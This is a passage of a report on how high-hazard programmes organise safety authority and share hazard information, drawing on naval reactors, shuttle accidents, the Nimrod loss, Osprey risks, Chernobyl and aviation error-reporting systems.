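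Bowman says his engineers first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable and only then looked for one that fitted the budget and schedule. If none fitted, they asked for more money or time. The contracts support this approach by paying the main contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so the contractors gain nothing extra by finishing early.

NASA (2003) followed a technical decision through the organisation as part of an exchange with the Navy that had begun the year before. One of the programme's laboratories writes a recommendation without first asking headquarters what it wants to hear. The recommendation must include any dissent within the laboratory and explain why the laboratory did not follow it. An engineer at headquarters then drafts a reply and circulates it to every section with a stake in the matter. Each reviewer considers whether the action is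 sound in their own discipline and suitable overall. The director receives a copy on pink paper and can put the reply on hold.

If reviewers cannot settle a disagreement with the author, they write a dissent, and the director hears both sides before deciding. When no one objects, managers are supposed to look for objections. Nobody may take official action by email. Rickover insisted on writing because "weaknesses overlooked in oral discussion become painfully obvious on the written page".

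Naval Reactors makes the engineers who design and maintain the equipment responsible for safety. Bowman calls this "mainstreaming" and contrasts it with a separate safety department that tries to impose its views on everyone else. Naval Reactors also has a small safety section, whose head has no equipment to deliver and so less reason to trade safety for cost. The section carries out safety analyses and checks whether colleagues have started to treat hazards as normal. It has no special veto and argues its case like any other section.

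The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), a civilian body that oversees the energy department's nuclear weapons sites, called Naval Reactors "a model program". Parts of it would be hard to copy, though. Naval Reactors does one thing, has worked with the same few contractors for decades and is largely exempt from outside regulators. It also depends heavily on its director, who interviews every officer who wants to join and settles every serious technical dispute. A bad director could do a great deal of damage in an eight-year term. An assessor should ask to read recent written dissents and find out what happened to them and to the careers of the people who wrote them.

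### What NASA lacked

In August 2002, NASA began an exchange with the Navy to look for ideas. In an interim report that December, NASA (2002) praised SUBSAFE for its clear requirements, few waivers and a compliance office independent of programme managers. On 1 February 2003, NASA suffered its second shuttle disaster when Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged the shuttle's wing during launch.

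The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that engineers had been worried about the foam strike while Columbia was still in orbit. Managers had seen foam strikes for 22 years and regarded them as a maintenance problem. The piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger than the objects NASA's damage model could handle. Managers had decided that the strike was harmless before the analysis began, and they did not authorise pictures of the wing. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent.

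The shuttle's managers were under budget and schedule pressure. The programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, and late launches delayed construction of the International Space Station. The same managers controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers, so they judged safety questions whose answers could delay their own programme.

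The two submarine programmes divided these powers differently.

| Programme | Who may waive a requirement | What safety staff can do | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle, to 2003 | The programme manager | Advise, then appeal to senior managers | Heads of NASA centres or headquarters officials |
| SUBSAFE | The technical authority | Halt certification | The head of Naval Sea Systems Command or an assistant secretary |
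| Naval Reactors | The technical sections, by written agreement | Object in writing, like any other section | The director |

NASA and the Navy also used requirements differently. The NASA team found that the Navy set minimum requirements that designers could achieve and then enforced them. NASA set ambitious requirements, expected designs to miss some of them and granted a waiver for each shortfall. NASA's approach might work if every waiver were reviewed rigorously, but it makes waivers routine, which makes a dangerous one hard to distinguish from the rest.

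The Board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. Only this authority could grant waivers. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The power to define an anomaly may matter most, because NASA managers stopped treating a foam strike as a safety issue once they had classed it as maintenance.

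The Board insisted on separate funding because NASA had already tried a weaker arrangement. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority. In 1990 Congress's auditor, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA never centralised the funding, and the problem persisted until the Columbia accident. An assessor can quickly check for the same problem elsewhere by asking whose budget pays the safety staff and who writes their performance reviews.

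The two 2003 reports disagree about Naval Reactors. According to the Board, Naval Reactors separates technical authority from programme management, as SUBSAFE does. The NASA team concluded that its organisation was closer to the shuttle programme's, because project officers and technical heads all report to one director, who makes the final decisions on both technical and programme matters. The NASA team's description is more exact. The Naval Reactors example therefore suggests that a programme can combine the two kinds of authority at the top if the person there is technically expert, stays for years and must read dissenting opinions. The shuttle programme did not reliably have any of these protections.

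Some of the difference also comes from the machines. The NASA team noted that naval reactors have large safety margins and respond slowly, so their crews have time to correct a fault, while failures on the shuttle or in a submarine's hull can quickly become catastrophic. In Perrow's terms, the reactors are less tightly coupled. The Navy also had more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation to learn from, compared with about three years in orbit for the shuttle.

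The Board also looked at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that checks US Air Force satellite launches and has no stake in schedule or cost. The Board reports a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% in the commercial sector. However, the figures do not adjust for differences between the rockets, and military customers could pay for more testing of every kind.

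The NASA team considered requiring agreement from the project manager, an independent engineer and an independent safety official. It warned that each added veto reduces the manager's authority, and therefore the manager's accountability. Responsibility for an accident then moves up to whoever sits above all three. Requiring all three to agree seems acceptable for safety waivers, despite this drawback, but it would be a poor way to run a whole programme.

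The praise for the Navy rests largely on what the Navy told its visitors. Sullivan acknowledged in October 2003 that nearly all of the exchange so far had been the Navy describing its practices to NASA. The visitors watched auditors at work in the submarine yard at Groton, Connecticut, but had not yet observed a submarine's certification audit when they wrote their second report.

### Nimrod and the British regulator

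Britain separated airworthiness from programme management after a similar accident. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people aboard. The defence secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to review the loss, and he reported in October 2009.

He concluded that fuel had probably escaped into a bay beside the wing and met a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines. The hazard had built up over decades. Engineers had extended the original hot-air system, and the RAF had hurriedly added in-flight refuelling during the Falklands War of 1982. In 2004 a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, which should have prompted a closer look.

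The RAF had paid for a safety case that ought to have exposed the danger. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared most of the Nimrod's safety case in the early 2000s for the Ministry of Defence's project team. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave called the safety case a "lamentable job". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports. BAE, its customer and QinetiQ all assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the exercise as paperwork.

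The review traced this attitude to budget cuts and repeated reorganisation after 1998. The leader of the Nimrod project team had delegated authority for airworthiness but was also responsible for cost and performance, much like the shuttle's manager. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that officers who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of airworthiness in the 1990s, but on top of their budget by 2004.

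Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. It is separate from the squadrons that fly the aircraft and the teams that buy them. It writes the rules for military flying, and approves and audits the organisations that design and maintain aircraft. The new rules also made named officers, called duty holders, personally answerable for the risk to life in the flying they control. This makes it possible to identify who accepted a given risk, which was difficult for the Nimrod.

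The regulator is independent of any one aircraft programme, but it is still part of the Ministry of Defence, so a defence secretary who wants to save money can cut its budget as well as the programme's. An assessor should look for occasions when the regulator has stopped or restricted flying against a commander's wishes.

The Nimrod safety case also suggests a way to test others without reading them in full. The assessor can count how many of the listed hazards are still open and trace a few to the engineer responsible. The independent adviser should be able to produce written comments on drafts and identify which ones led to changes, but QinetiQ, the adviser on Nimrod, would have had little to show.

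### Falsified steel tests

Separating offices cannot stop people from falsifying the records that SUBSAFE relies on. A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which Bradken bought in 2008, supplied high-strength steel castings for US submarine hulls. According to federal prosecutors, its director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches between 1985 and 2017, about half of the high-strength steel the foundry made for the Navy. Toughness affects whether steel cracks in a collision.

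Bradken agreed in 2020 to pay $10.9 million. Thomas pleaded guilty the following year, and in 2022 a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison. The Navy had to pay for extra checks and maintenance to keep the affected submarines safe, though prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed.

The fraud came to light when a metallurgist whom the foundry was training to replace Thomas noticed suspicious results. Decades of audits by the Navy and its shipbuilders had missed it. The auditors compared certificates with requirements, and the certificates met them. The fraud was under way in 2002, when NASA's visitors praised the Navy's "rigorous" checking.

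Thomas told investigators that she had passed some batches because she thought it was "stupid" to require a test at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. People are more likely to break a rule if they see no point in it. Naval Reactors encourages its engineers to write "Why?" documents, which record the reason for a technical decision. A supplier's laboratory could benefit from the same kind of explanation.

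Repeating tests would have been a stronger protection than reading certificates. If half of a supplier's batches have false results, and a repeat test reliably exposes a false one, then retesting five batches chosen at random will find at least one false result about 97% of the time. Even if only one batch in ten were false, 29 repeat tests would give a 95% chance of finding one. An assessor should ask how often someone outside the supplier retests the metal, and should compare the testing machine's original output with the figures on the certificate. An assessor should also visit any supplier whose difficult tests almost never fail.

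### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey kept flying for years with serious hazards that engineers had already recorded. The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy use it, and a joint programme office manages it. Four fatal accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members.

Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which oversees the aircraft's engineering, ordered a review in September 2023, after three of those accidents. Two months later an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan, killing eight, and the services grounded the fleet for about three months. NAVAIR published the review on 12 December 2025, the same day GAO released its own.

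The Osprey programme office had made 79 formal assessments of risks in the aircraft's systems since 2010. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the office had not fully dealt with 34 of them. Six of these concerned general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years, and 17 had been open for six to 14 years. Moldafsky told Congress in *Osprey Aircraft* (2026) that only one other Navy or Marine Corps aircraft had more unresolved "catastrophic" risks, a class that covers death or the loss of an aircraft.

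NAVAIR's reviewers reached much the same conclusion. The Air Current, an aviation news service, quotes their finding that staff often identified risks but did not work them "to closure", so the danger grew. Defense One (2025) reports that both reviews found a long history of unresolved maintenance problems.

The gearboxes that drive the rotors show how a known risk can remain unresolved. The programme had known for more than a decade that tiny impurities in the steel could crack a gear. NAVAIR decided to make critical gears from steel melted three times instead of twice, which removes more impurities. According to a December 2024 assessment reported by The Air Current, this would cut the risk by 85% but would not bring catastrophic failures below one in a million flight hours. If so, the original risk was more than six times that limit. The assessment concluded that the risk would remain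 "Serious" for the foreseeable future.

The programme aims to finish the gearbox work by 2033 and to replace the input quill assembly, another troublesome part, by 2034 (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2025). Until then, crews depend on restrictions and vibration monitoring.

NAVAIR's reviewers also found that the programme had no standard for cumulative risk. Officials accepted hazards one at a time, but a crew faces them all on the same flight. If 28 independent faults each caused one catastrophe per million flight hours, together they would cause about 28. Each could look tolerable on its own form. (The Osprey's actual risks vary in size, so this is only an illustration.)

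GAO found that nobody had clear responsibility for seeing known risks through to a solution. The three services had different priorities and tolerances for risk, and funding for fixes was unsteady. Maintenance crews were overstretched and pilots were moving through training faster than before, but the programme office ruled such problems out of scope because each service manages its own people. The investigation of the crash off Japan found that the programme office had not passed on the results of earlier gearbox assessments, so the services had less chance to change their training and guidance.

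Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, disputes GAO's account. He argues that the aircraft's long-run accident record is near the middle for American military aviation, and that the larger problem is underfunding, weaker training and strained maintenance across many fleets. GAO's own figures give him some support. Of the 242 causes that investigators reported for serious accidents, 138 were human error and 73 were failures of parts.

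His argument about the accident rate is weaker. The Marine Corps had 8.6 serious Osprey accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2015–2022 and 13.9 in the following two years. The Air Force's rate rose from 50.6 to 88.7, but it flies only about 50 Ospreys, so a few accidents can change its rate a lot. Even an average accident record would not excuse leaving a catastrophic risk unresolved for nine years. NAVAIR (2025) maintains that the aircraft is airworthy under its current controls and says it is acting on all 32 of the review's recommendations.

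For a programme like this one, the most useful document is the list of open risks. Each entry should show the risk's age, the person responsible, the money assigned to it and the deadline for fixing it. It should also state what crews may not do in the meantime and what happens if the deadline is missed. The assessor should then ask who has added the risks together and which senior officer signed for the total. GAO made five recommendations, including setting clear responsibility for resolving known risks. The Pentagon agreed with all five, and all were still open in July 2026.

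## Deciding who is told about a hazard

The Osprey's programme office did not pass its gearbox assessments to the services that flew the aircraft. In a classified programme, passing on such a warning can be illegal unless the recipient needs it for their job. Under this need-to-know rule, someone must decide in advance who needs the information, and that person may not understand the hazard well enough to see whom it threatens. Such mistakes, and others that secrecy made easier, have left plant workers, weapon designers, reactor operators and shuttle controllers without facts they needed.

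### Workers: uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the US Army's Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Its plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, prepared uranium for the bomb by separating uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, later described the secrecy between the two sites in *Los Alamos From Below*. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers below them did not know what the plant was for.

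Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring its uranium-235, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. When they said they would, he asked, "Won't it explode?" The Army took the alarm that followed as proof that it should not have let any information through.

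The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. It concluded that an accident was impossible because it did not know that water slows neutrons, which allows a chain reaction to start with much less uranium-235.

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If enough of these split further nuclei, the reaction sustains itself, a condition called criticality. The new neutrons move very fast, which makes them fairly unlikely to split a nucleus they meet. Water slows neutrons because its hydrogen nuclei have almost the same mass as a neutron and absorb much of the neutron's energy in each collision. Slow neutrons are hundreds of times more likely to split uranium-235. A bare metal sphere needs roughly 50 kilograms of uranium-235 to become critical, but in water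 less than one kilogram can be enough.

Feynman talks of the plant blowing up, which overstates the danger. A solution that becomes critical heats up and bubbles, which usually stops the reaction before it does much damage to the building. The burst of radiation can still kill people nearby.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to note every place where uranium would collect. Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts, one for solutions and the other, under Feynman, for dry powder in boxes. When Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the results, he found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but missed others on the far side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through a wall.

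The remedies were simple. Workers could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes further apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give these instructions without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not obey "a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works". He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos would otherwise accept no responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

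Oak Ridge's engineers then formed groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. Some months later they showed Feynman drawings of a plant in which no single stuck valve was supposed to cause a dangerous build-up. Feynman was unsure which symbol meant a valve, so he pointed at one and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a real fault, which they could recognise because they now knew what they were trying to prevent.

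Feynman told this story decades later, for laughs, with himself as the hero, but the hazard was real. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists 22 accidental chain reactions at plants that processed nuclear material. Thirteen happened in the Soviet Union or Russia, including seven at Mayak, which made plutonium for Soviet weapons. Seven happened in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. All but one of the 22 involved a solution or slurry. These counts are not accident rates, which would depend on how much material each country processed.

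One of the American accidents occurred at Oak Ridge itself, in June 1958, when uranium solution became critical in a drum. The physics was no longer secret there by then, so telling people about a hazard does not guarantee that they will avoid it, but it lets them learn from each accident. Hugh Paxton, a Los Alamos veteran who wrote the review's foreword, recalls that publishing an account of a serious accident at the laboratory "brought out obscure causes" that specialists then had to consider.

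From 1967 onward, American engineers could read a collection of such accounts, but it did not include the Soviet cases until the 2000 edition, after scientists from the two countries had begun working together. Fifteen of the 22 accidents happened between 1958 and 1968, so engineers in the West lacked a shared account of many of the most relevant cases for more than thirty years.

### Designers: the disputed count of nuclear weapon accidents

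Sandia's weapon safety engineers had clearances and an obvious need to know about accidents, but they did not see many of the armed forces' reports on them. The evidence comes mainly from Eric Schlosser, a journalist who obtained internal records under the Freedom of Information Act for a book on nuclear weapon accidents.

In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser said that a 225-page defence department document covering July 1957 to March 1967 listed about 1,000 accidents and incidents. He had shown it to Stevens, of Sandia, and to Bob Peurifoy, who had directed weapon development there. Neither had seen it before, and many of the events were new to them.

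The figures in circulation measure different things.

| Record | Period | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence department list | 1950–1980 | 32 | Accidents that meet the department's definition |
| Internal defence department list | July 1957 – March 1967 | About 1,000 | Accidents and incidents, many of them trivial |
| Sandia study of 1970 | 1950 – March 1968 | At least 1,200 | Weapons involved in "significant" accidents and incidents |

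The official definition covers events such as a fire, an explosion, a release of radioactivity or the unauthorised launch or jettisoning of a weapon. Schlosser accepts that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have caused a nuclear detonation, but he objects more to what the list omits. One omission is an accident in January 1961 at Lakenheath in England, where an American fighter dropped its fuel tanks as the pilot started the engines. The fuel caught fire and flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft before firefighters put them out. Schlosser says both governments denied the accident.

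According to Nextgov's *Q&A*, another interview with Schlosser, the Pentagon considered hundreds of incidents too minor to report to Sandia's safety officials. In one, corrosion set off explosive bolts that blew the warhead off a Jupiter missile. In another, a short circuit caused smoke to pour from a warhead. For a designer, such incidents are unplanned tests of how a weapon behaves when something goes wrong, and they are just as informative when no harm results.

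Designers also lacked information about how the armed forces used the weapons. Schlosser says that nobody consulted the designers in the 1950s when crews began taking bombs out of bunkers and loading them on aircraft for ground alert. A bomb on an aircraft is at risk from fuel fires, wiring faults and runway crashes, which are unlikely in a bunker.

Sandia had some information, since its own study produced the total of 1,200 weapons. The records also do not establish Schlosser's suggestion that there may have been thousands of serious incidents. But he is right that the official total is a poor guide for engineers. Under the 1968 safety standard, the overall risk depends on how many weapons have accidents. If all 1,200 weapons had been in conditions severe enough to count, and each had just met the one-in-a-million limit, the combined chance of a detonation would have been about one in 830.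 For 32 accidents with one weapon each, it would have been about one in 31,000. Many of the incidents were probably too mild to count, but an engineer would need the reports to judge which.

### Sister sites: Leningrad and Chernobyl

On 30 November 1975, an accident near Leningrad released radioactivity from the first of the Soviet Union's RBMKs, a series of large power reactors. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel tube. By the following May, experts appointed by the ministry responsible for the reactor's design understood that the design was at fault, and they asked for a faster emergency shutdown system. The same ministry made the country's nuclear weapons and, until 1984, contained the reactor safety regulator.

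A Soviet commission found in 1991 that nobody had told the people in charge of the other RBMK plants what had really caused the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, includes the commission's full report.

Operators did receive a new rule after the Leningrad accident. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue with the equivalent of fewer than 26 control rods in the core, and had to shut down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was there to help them spread power evenly through the core. They did not know that breaking it could make the reactor unstable. In an RBMK, steam absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so extra boiling can raise the power, which causes more boiling. The effect is stronger when few control rods are in the core to absorb neutrons. The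 colonel at Oak Ridge had at first wanted to issue the same kind of unexplained rule.

Engineers discovered another flaw at the end of 1983. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When the rod was fully withdrawn, there was a column of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could begin with a brief rise in power at the bottom of the core.

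Engineers found this during the first tests of a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants. He said he would change the design and limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but he did neither. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

On 26 April 1986, operators running an electrical test at Chernobyl had withdrawn almost all the reactor's control rods. A later calculation found that the equivalent of eight remained in the core. The operators probably did not know this figure, because the computer that worked it out took 10 to 15 minutes and stood about 50 metres from the control desk. They pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40, and three seconds later alarms showed a rapid rise in power. Research after the accident found that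 with the equivalent of seven rods in the core, a shutdown would have added to the reaction for the first eight seconds.

The IAEA's advisers consider the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", although nobody knows for certain what started the surge. They also blame the operators for changing the test as they went along, when the reactor was already in a condition the plan did not cover.

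Keeping information from the operators explains only part of this. After the Leningrad accident, officials withheld the true cause. In 1983 the warning did reach organisations that could have acted on it, but nobody checked whether they had. Within a month and a half of the Chernobyl disaster, officials announced measures that included inserting all the long control rods further into the core and doubling the required minimum from 15 to 30. They could hardly have done this so quickly unless they already understood the problem.

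### Decision makers in real time: STS-27

The space shuttle Atlantis took off on 2 December 1988 for STS-27, a secret US defence department mission. About 85 seconds later, insulation from the nose of the right-hand booster rocket probably broke off and hit the shuttle's heat shield, according to Thomas (1989), who chaired NASA's review of the damage.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Space Shuttle Astronauts Tell All* (2024) recounts that mission control asked the crew to inspect the shuttle's right side with the camera on its robot arm. The astronauts saw what looked like hundreds of damaged tiles, with scars extending towards the front edge of the wing. The commander, Hoot Gibson, thought they were going to die.

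Security procedures for the mission forbade sending pictures to the ground, but Big Think reports that NASA and the defence department agreed on a slow, encrypted video link, which produced grainy images. Gibson had already described the damage. According to AmericaSpace's *‘Dying All Tensed-Up’* (2018), controllers answered that the pictures did not appear to show a significant breach of the heat shield.

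Atlantis landed safely. Inspectors counted 707 damaged places, 298 of them more than an inch across, according to NASA's *STS-27R OV-104 Orbiter TPS Damage Review Team Summary Report* (1989). On earlier flights the right side had averaged just over eight that large. One tile was missing, but the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle’s Tiles Take Beating but No Delay in Next Mission Is Seen* reported that inspectors found no heat damage there.

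The crew had described the damage to the controllers, who mistakenly treated a poor picture as evidence that it was slight, although the picture was too poor to judge the damage from. Better images might not have saved the crew if the damage had been worse. An STS-27 astronaut's child, writing for Rebellion Research, doubts that anyone could have done much about it in orbit. But controllers who understood the danger could at least have looked for options. Such a misjudgement can also happen without secrecy, as it did in 2003 when managers declined to photograph Columbia's wing.

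### The case for secrecy

The Army had good reason to worry about spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with official permission to work there, was carrying secrets to Santa Fe for the Soviet Union. Once a spy has passed the background check, limiting what each cleared person can see may be the only remaining protection.

Hazard information can also reveal secrets. A warning that a stray current can arm a certain switch would help a saboteur. Limits on how much uranium may be stored in one room could indicate how fast a country is producing it. A list of weapon accidents shows where the weapons were, which may include countries whose governments have not admitted to hosting them. A video of a space shuttle's damaged tiles might show part of a secret satellite. Reports that seem harmless individually may reveal a design or a deployment if an enemy collects enough of them.

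Schlosser accepts that officials created compartments to keep secrets from the Soviet Union, but in his view the compartments were "very effective at keeping one part of the national-security system unaware" of what another was doing. He also found that officials often classified documents to avoid embarrassment. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a document was classified for security or to avoid embarrassment, because a weakness in a weapon is usually embarrassing as well.

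These arguments are much weaker against telling people inside the programme than against publication. Stevens and Peurifoy already knew how the weapons worked, so accident reports would have added little to what a spy in their position could steal. Likewise, Chernobyl's operators already worked with the control rods every day.

### Classifying the hazard separately from the design

A programme can avoid much of this conflict by deciding separately, for each document, who may see the design and who may see the hazard. The hazard information includes what can go wrong, under what conditions, how to prevent it, and enough about why it happens for people to recognise an unfamiliar version of it. American rules already require officials to mark which portions of a document are classified, so they can describe the hazard in a portion with a lower classification or in a separate notice.

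The four cases suggest where the line might have gone.

| Case | What people needed to know | What officials could still have kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Safe amounts and spacing, and why water matters | The bomb's design and the number planned |
| Sandia | What happened to each weapon and how crews handled it | Locations, units and war plans |
| Chernobyl | The real cause at Leningrad, and what fully withdrawn rods could do | Anything about weapons production |
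| STS-27 | What the damaged tiles looked like in a clear picture | The satellite and its purpose |

Criticality data show that a government can publish hazard information even about nuclear weapons plants. A worker needs to know how much uranium can safely go into a tank of a given shape, how far apart to keep containers and which materials absorb or slow neutrons. None of this explains how to build a working bomb. The American Nuclear Society notes that descriptions of the known criticality accidents are now publicly available. McLaughlin and colleagues include diagrams of the equipment involved, some of it from plants that once made material for American and Soviet weapons.

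Publishing even this data carries a risk, because it would also help a new nuclear state run its plants without killing its staff. Governments evidently decided that the risk was worth accepting. Physics is also an easy case because it is the same in every plant. A fault in a particular switch cannot be described so generally, so it is usually sensible to tell every cleared person who designs, handles or repairs the switch, and to publish nothing until the weapon has left service.

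Someone must also be able to release a warning quickly. The colonel at Oak Ridge needed five minutes to do so. On STS-27, NASA had to reach agreement with the defence department while the damaged shuttle was in orbit. A programme should name an official who can approve a release at any hour, and should test the secure link beforehand with the kind of pictures or data an emergency would require. If the link is too poor to settle a question, the people using it should assume the worse answer.

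At least one safety engineer needs access to the hazard reports from every compartment. Otherwise two groups may each know half of a problem, as happened at Oak Ridge with the people storing boxes on either side of a wall. This engineer would be a valuable target for a spy, which is a reason to limit the access to hazard reports and give it to few people. Each warning should also have a named owner who records what every recipient did about it. The RBMK's chief designer sent out his warning in good time, and a list of recipients who had not replied might have kept it from being forgotten.

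Explaining the work to the people doing it can improve their output as well as safety. Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission for him to tell them. The group had solved three problems in the previous nine months, and it solved nine in the next three months. The soldiers invented better methods and worked nights without being asked. Feynman credits the explanation for most of the improvement, but the group also had a new, more attentive manager and had begun to run several problems at once.

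An assessor can check how well a programme informs its people without reading any secret designs. Operators should be able to explain why a limit exists and what would happen if they broke it. The safety engineers' list of incidents should match the logs kept by the units that handle the equipment. The assessor can also trace one old warning to the people it was meant to protect, since a distribution list shows only where it was sent.

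## Getting errors and near misses reported up a chain of command

A programme can warn people only about hazards it knows of, and it often learns of a hazard when somebody makes a mistake. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020), which Congress ordered after a run of fatal crashes, attributes about 80% of aviation mishaps to errors by aircrew or mechanics. ("Mishap" is the US military's word for an unplanned event that causes death, injury or damage.) When an error does no harm, the person who made it may be the only one who knows. In an armed service, that person would normally have to tell a superior who writes their evaluations and can punish them. Civil aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s and solved much of it by having pilots report their errors to somebody other than the people who could punish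 them.

### How civilian crews report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to a NASA presentation. United told its own pilots, but the airlines had no way to share such warnings with one another.

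The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the following May. Pilots had little reason to report their own errors to an agency that could suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's view that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". In April 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

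NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a system in which pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants send in reports online or by post, and two analysts screen each report within five working days. If a report describes a continuing danger, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, without naming the reporter. Analysts group reports about the same event, choose some for closer study and may phone a reporter to clear up a detail. They then return the top strip of the form, with the reporter's name and a date stamp, and delete NASA's copy of those details. After a final check, NASA adds the anonymous record to a public database and destroys the original.

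The returned strip proves that the reporter filed, which can protect a pilot from punishment. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the breach was inadvertent, the pilot filed within 10 days of it or of learning about it, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence. The FAA may not ask NASA for anything that could identify the people involved.

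The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and averaged 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had taken in 2.07 million reports and sent out 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. NASA cannot make anyone act on an alert. The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, because people choose whether to file and some presumably do so mainly for the immunity.

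A secret programme could copy most of this by giving NASA's role to a cleared office outside the chain of command. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because if only a dozen people have access to a compartment, they can probably guess who wrote an unsigned report. People who report errors would therefore depend more on the promise of immunity, which would have to come from whoever has the power to punish them.

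### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators have a system for sharing reports widely without publishing them, which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A similar incident had occurred 18 months earlier, in September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open and the operators mistakenly cut off emergency cooling water, as those at Three Mile Island later did. The Ohio reactor was at low power and its crew noticed the valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

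The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later in 1979. Its staff collect reports of events from every American plant, pick out the significant ones and send the lessons to the other plants. Its inspectors then visit plants to check what each has done about those lessons. The industry's mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums, so ignoring a lesson may raise a plant's premiums. The institute keeps its reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withhold its copies from the public.

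This arrangement would suit a group of secret programmes better than NASA's public database, but it has failed at least once. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The industry had been circulating warnings about that kind of corrosion for years.

### What the armed forces must report

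The US armed forces classify mishaps by the harm done. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a 2025 accident near Washington, gives the current threshold for Class A, and GAO gives the one for Class B. All the thresholds were somewhat lower before October 2019, which complicates comparisons over time.

| Class | Damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
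| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | Injury that requires time off work |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | Lesser injury or illness that the service must record |

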